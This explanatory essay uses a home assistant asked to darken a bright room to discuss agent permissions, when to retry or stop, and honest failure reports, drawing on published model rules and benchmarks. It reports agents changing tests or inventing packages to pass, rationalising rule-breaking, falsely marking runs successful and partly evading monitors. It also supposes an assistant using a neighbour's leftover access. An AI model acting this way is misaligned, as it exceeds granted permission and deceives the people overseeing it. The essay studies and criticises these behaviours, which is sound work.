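By the tenth sunny afternoon, the person may also wonder why the assistant hasn't found a better way to darken the room. Suppose it looks and finds three. The first is the household's motorised terrace awning, which the person connected to the assistant to keep rain off the furniture. The second is the upstairs neighbour's awning. She gave the assistant access last summer so that it could retract the awning in storms while she was on holiday, and the access still works. The third is a motor that would let the assistant lower the blind, which it could buy from a shop with the person's stored card. Extending either awning would dim the room to about 300 lux.

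### Being able and being allowed

The assistant can use any of these, so the only thing it might lack now is permission. Slavkovik and colleagues held that a user's permission can't make an impossible task possible. Being able to do something doesn't give the assistant permission either, so it isn't entitled to use a password just because the password still works.

The assistant needs little new permission to extend the terrace awning. The person gave it control of the awning and asked for less light, which the awning would provide. Unless a household rule forbids it, the assistant can extend the awning and say so. It should ask first if somebody is sunbathing on the terrace or the wind might tear the fabric.

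Only the neighbour can permit the use of her awning to shade someone else's reading chair, because she has agreed only to storm protection. The assistant can tell the person in the bright room that the neighbour's awning would help and offer to send the neighbour a message.

A complaint about the light doesn't authorise the agent to buy a motor. The person needs to agree to the product, the price and who will fit it, and in a rented flat the landlord may have to agree to the drilling. A standing budget for household supplies would cover a light bulb but probably not a motor.

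The assistant should say whether it lacks access or permission. If it has working access to the awning upstairs but needs the neighbour's permission, "I can't use the awning upstairs" is false, and the person may not realise that one phone call might solve the problem. The assistant should instead say "I'd need your neighbour's permission", so the person knows whom to call.

### The case for trying again

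Many apparent limits disappear on a second attempt. The assistant that found the terrace awning had spent nine afternoons giving a mistaken explanation because it had looked only at devices in the room. People may also resent an agent that gives up early, as they resented the idle robot in Lee and colleagues' stories.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) reviews agents that prepare a computer to run a software project, usually by installing the packages of code that the project depends on. One agent, Repo2Run, which revises its steps when something fails, succeeded with 86.0 percent of projects, compared with 6.0 percent for pipreqs, a tool that doesn't work by trial and error. Matter also removed a necessary component from each of three real projects. Another agent, SetupX, found all three components in public sources and restored them, whereas an agent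 that stopped at the first missing component would have failed every time.

However, persistence also produces false successes. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave coding agents ordinary tasks and tasks that nobody could complete honestly. When agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed, their average success on the ordinary tasks rose from 80 to 83 percent, and the share they appeared to complete of one set of impossible tasks rose from 33 to 38 percent.

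If one task in ten is impossible and every extra pass on the other tasks is genuine, retries would add about 27 real successes and 5 false ones per 1,000 tasks. Retrying is worthwhile if somebody can tell the real successes from the false ones, but not if a false success leaves a door unlocked.

### The case for stopping

Someone who says "It's too bright in here" is probably thinking of the lamp and the blind, and knows what happens when a lamp goes off. They haven't thought about the awning upstairs, so they can't have accepted its side effects, such as a neighbour's plants getting no sun all day. An assistant tries the obvious means first, so the longer it looks, the less it can tell from the original request whether the person would approve of what it finds.

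The assistant may not be able to judge the side effects either. Its registry lists the commands an awning accepts, but not the loose bracket the owner knows about. Each attempt can also change something, so an agent that tries five things before giving up may have five changes to undo.

The case for stopping is mainly an argument against acting, so it is largely compatible with the case for trying again, which is mainly an argument for searching. An assistant can usually keep reading its registry, sensor readings and product manuals without harming anyone, although even looking through a neighbour's balcony camera would require the neighbour's permission. Before it acts on what it finds, it should check who controls the device, whether the person would expect this use of it, and whether the action can be reversed. If it is unsure about any of these, it should propose the action and wait for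 a reply.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in September 2025 the company added two principles for agents to the Model Spec, its published rules. The first is to keep to an agreed scope, "like a consultant operating under a Scope of Work for a client", with the user explicitly or implicitly agreeing to "permitted actions, subgoals, and costs". The second is to control side effects by preferring reversible steps, causing little disruption, and minimizing and disclosing irreversible actions. Under these principles, the terrace awning is probably within the implicit agreement, but the motor is outside it because of its cost.

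The current version of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar overall to its predecessor, with some additions relevant to the bright room. One is that a model should not get round a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly, so if the neighbour has an assistant, asking it to extend her awning is no better than extending it directly. Asking the neighbour herself is different, because she can give permission. Another is that a model that notices a new opportunity the user might want should check with them, which applies to the blind motor.

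KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports an OpenAI example of a standing permission, in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details on a bill have changed. The user approved routine payments, and a bill with new bank details is less routine. Similarly, the neighbour's permission covered storms during one holiday. KIberblick also notes that a model shouldn't store a request made in one context as a lasting preference.

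Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI moved the rule on controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level. Nobody in a conversation could override the rule before, but now a user can explicitly set it aside. A user might tell the assistant not to worry about the terrace furniture, which seems reasonable if the furniture is theirs. It is less clear what should happen when the side effects fall on a neighbour who isn't part of the conversation. A related rule, still at root level, requires a model to "treat the side effects of its actions as real" unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test.

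OpenAI asks its models to be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about, according to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An assistant that has sent a command to the awning but hasn't checked whether it moved should therefore say so. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and the company acknowledges that those in use "do not yet fully reflect" it.

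Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz compares the two and describes the constitution as notable for "its emphasis on character and virtue", while the Model Spec consists of rules of action. Under either approach, the assistant would leave the neighbour's awning alone, whether because the awning is outside its agreed scope or because a considerate guest wouldn't touch it just because the password worked. A user can look up a rule and complain if the assistant breaks it, but good character might help more in a case that no rule anticipated.

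The difference is one of degree, since OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also calls for good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Both companies consider it a fault to work around a restriction. In October 2026, Anthropic reported on cases it had investigated in which Claude took unintended actions. In most of them, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

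### Tasks with no valid solution

To test whether agents stop when they should, researchers need tasks on which an honest agent must report failure. One example is the original bright room, where the assistant can adjust only the lamp. If it reports that it has lowered the room to 300 lux, researchers know without inspecting the room that something is wrong. Either the sensor has failed, something is covering it, or the assistant made up the figure.

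Zhong and colleagues built the same certainty into programming tasks. Each task comes with a written description of what a program should do and a set of automatic tests. They had a language model alter the tests so that they contradicted the description. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to deny that 7 is prime. If $S$ is the set of programs that follow the description and $T$ is the set that pass the tests, then

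$$S \cap T = \varnothing$$

so any program that passes has departed from the description. The agents' instructions told them to put the description first, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a flawed test. Zhong and colleagues therefore count every pass as cheating.

The researchers made two versions of each task. The "one-off" version changes a single expected answer, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. For the 349 tasks based on repairs to real software, they checked that both the known correct repair and the unchanged code failed the altered tests.

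GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off repair tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. On short, self-contained problems with one-off changes, it passed only 2.9 percent. Difficulty didn't seem to be why the agents cheated, since they cheated more on repair tasks whose original, solvable versions were easier.

GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of the short problems with conflicting tests under a looser prompt, and on 1 percent under the strictest. The 92 percent is harder to interpret as dishonesty, because the loosest prompt asked for code that followed the description and also passed every test. This was impossible, and a programmer might guess that the tests reflected what the client wanted. The strict prompt removed that excuse, but GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the conflicting repair tasks under it.

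Reading an agent's work afterwards is an imperfect safeguard. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for cheating in the records of successful runs. The models caught 86 to 89 percent of it on the short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the repairs, where agents sometimes gave plausible reasons for what they had done. One agent wrote code that contradicted its task and explained it as a way of staying compatible with older software.

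The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, but Matter found similar behaviour in newer models in November 2026. Matter wrote small software projects that each needed an invented package, supposedly available only from a private server or a vendor. The agent could not legitimately obtain the package, and unlike in some of Cheng and colleagues' tasks, no real substitute existed. The tests could pass only if the agent made up a replacement or changed the tests.

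SetupX, running on Qwen3.5 Plus, made a false replacement in all 16 runs without a rule against it. With an explicit rule in its prompt, it still did so in 15 of 24 runs. Some agents mentioned the rule and then redefined what they were doing. One wrote that supplying the package was "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". Similarly, an assistant could reason that the neighbour gave it access for bad weather, and that strong sun counts as weather.

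SetupX and Repo2Run also marked most of these runs as successful. Repo2Run, for instance, checks that the tests are ready to run, not that they pass. Software that works as designed can therefore give a person a false report of success because its designer chose the wrong check.

### Giving the agent a way to stop

Zhong and colleagues reduced cheating by letting agents flag a task for a human and end the attempt. On the conflicting repairs, the cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for OpenAI's o3, with a fairly small loss on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

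Matter used a simpler, purpose-built agent to test which parts of such a remedy make a difference. The table shows how many times in 16 runs the agent cheated when a package it needed was unavailable.

| Added to the agent | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| Policy and tool | 16 | 5 |
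| Policy and tool, with replacement packages expressly forbidden | 2 | 0 |
| A direct instruction to stop and explain | 3 | 0 |
| Direct instruction and tool, with a report ending the run | 0 | 0 |

Providing the reporting tool alone had no effect, and neither model used it. The general policy seems to have been too vague for Qwen, which stopped most of its cheating only when the rule named the forbidden act. With the direct instruction alone, Qwen cheated in three runs and continued the other 13 until the 60-step limit. A home assistant that behaved as Qwen did in those 13 runs would break no rule, but it would never tell the person that it was making no progress. When a report also ended the run, Qwen reported failure in 15 of its 16 runs.

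The differences between 0, 2 and 3 could easily be chance, and the runs covered only two missing packages. But Matter also included a similar project that the agent could set up properly, a control that many tests of refusal lack. The agents set it up in every run and never reported a problem with it, so the remedies hadn't simply taught them to give up.

The full remedy worked less well when Matter added it to existing agents. Repo2Run cheated in 15 of 16 runs without the remedy and in all 16 with it. Making the report a tool like the agent's other actions reduced this to 13. The number fell to zero only when Matter also removed a reminder that appeared after every step and replaced the original prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing the tests. SetupX reached zero without a new prompt. A home assistant constantly reminded to reach 300 lux might also have trouble stopping, even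 with a good rule about the neighbour's awning.

Evidence from a larger group of models also supports combining a rule with a way to report. In a 2026 study summarised by Matter, Francesca Gomez tested eight models on coding tasks. The cheating rate was 23.6 percent without any remedy, 15.0 percent with a reporting channel, 9.7 percent with a policy and 5.3 percent with both. Gomez detected no loss in completed work, and when agents reported a defect, they diagnosed it correctly 99.4 percent of the time.

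An agent can also stop without telling anyone why. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave three models repair tasks adapted from ImpossibleBench and told them at the start that the tests contradicted each other. Under Zhang's own strict instructions, with no further information, Claude Fable 5.1 referred the matter to a human in all six runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in three of six and refused in two others, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of seven. When the prompt instead told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, again with no further information, none of the three models referred the matter to a human, including Fable in seven runs. The numbers are small, but they suggest that telling an agent to stop isn't enough to get a report, so a designer who wants one should ask for it.

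### What a truthful report of failure contains

Suppose the assistant turns off the lamp and extends the terrace awning, but the awning jams halfway. It could report:

"It's still too bright, at about 500 lux. I turned off the lamp and tried the terrace awning, but it's stuck halfway and I can't pull it back in. Someone needs to lower the blind by hand, and to look at the awning before the wind picks up."

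The report starts with what remains undone, because the person asked for a darker room and will want to know whether they have one. It then lists what the assistant tried, including the failed command to the awning, so that nobody repeats it. If the assistant stopped because it lacked permission, it should say that too, for example, "Your neighbour's awning would also help, but I haven't asked her."

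The assistant has to report unwanted changes as well as useful ones, and it should base its report on a check made after the action. The 500 lux is a new sensor reading, whereas "the awning is out" would only be an inference from the command the assistant sent. If the sensor is offline, the assistant should say that it doesn't know how bright the room is now.

Finally, the assistant's report has to identify who could do the rest. Göbelbecker and colleagues' method can show that the blind is what matters, but not who can reach it. If the person can't reach it, the assistant should offer to message someone else in the household. If nobody is at home, the blind can wait, but the assistant should still tell the owner that the awning is half open, because the wind may rise before anyone gets back.
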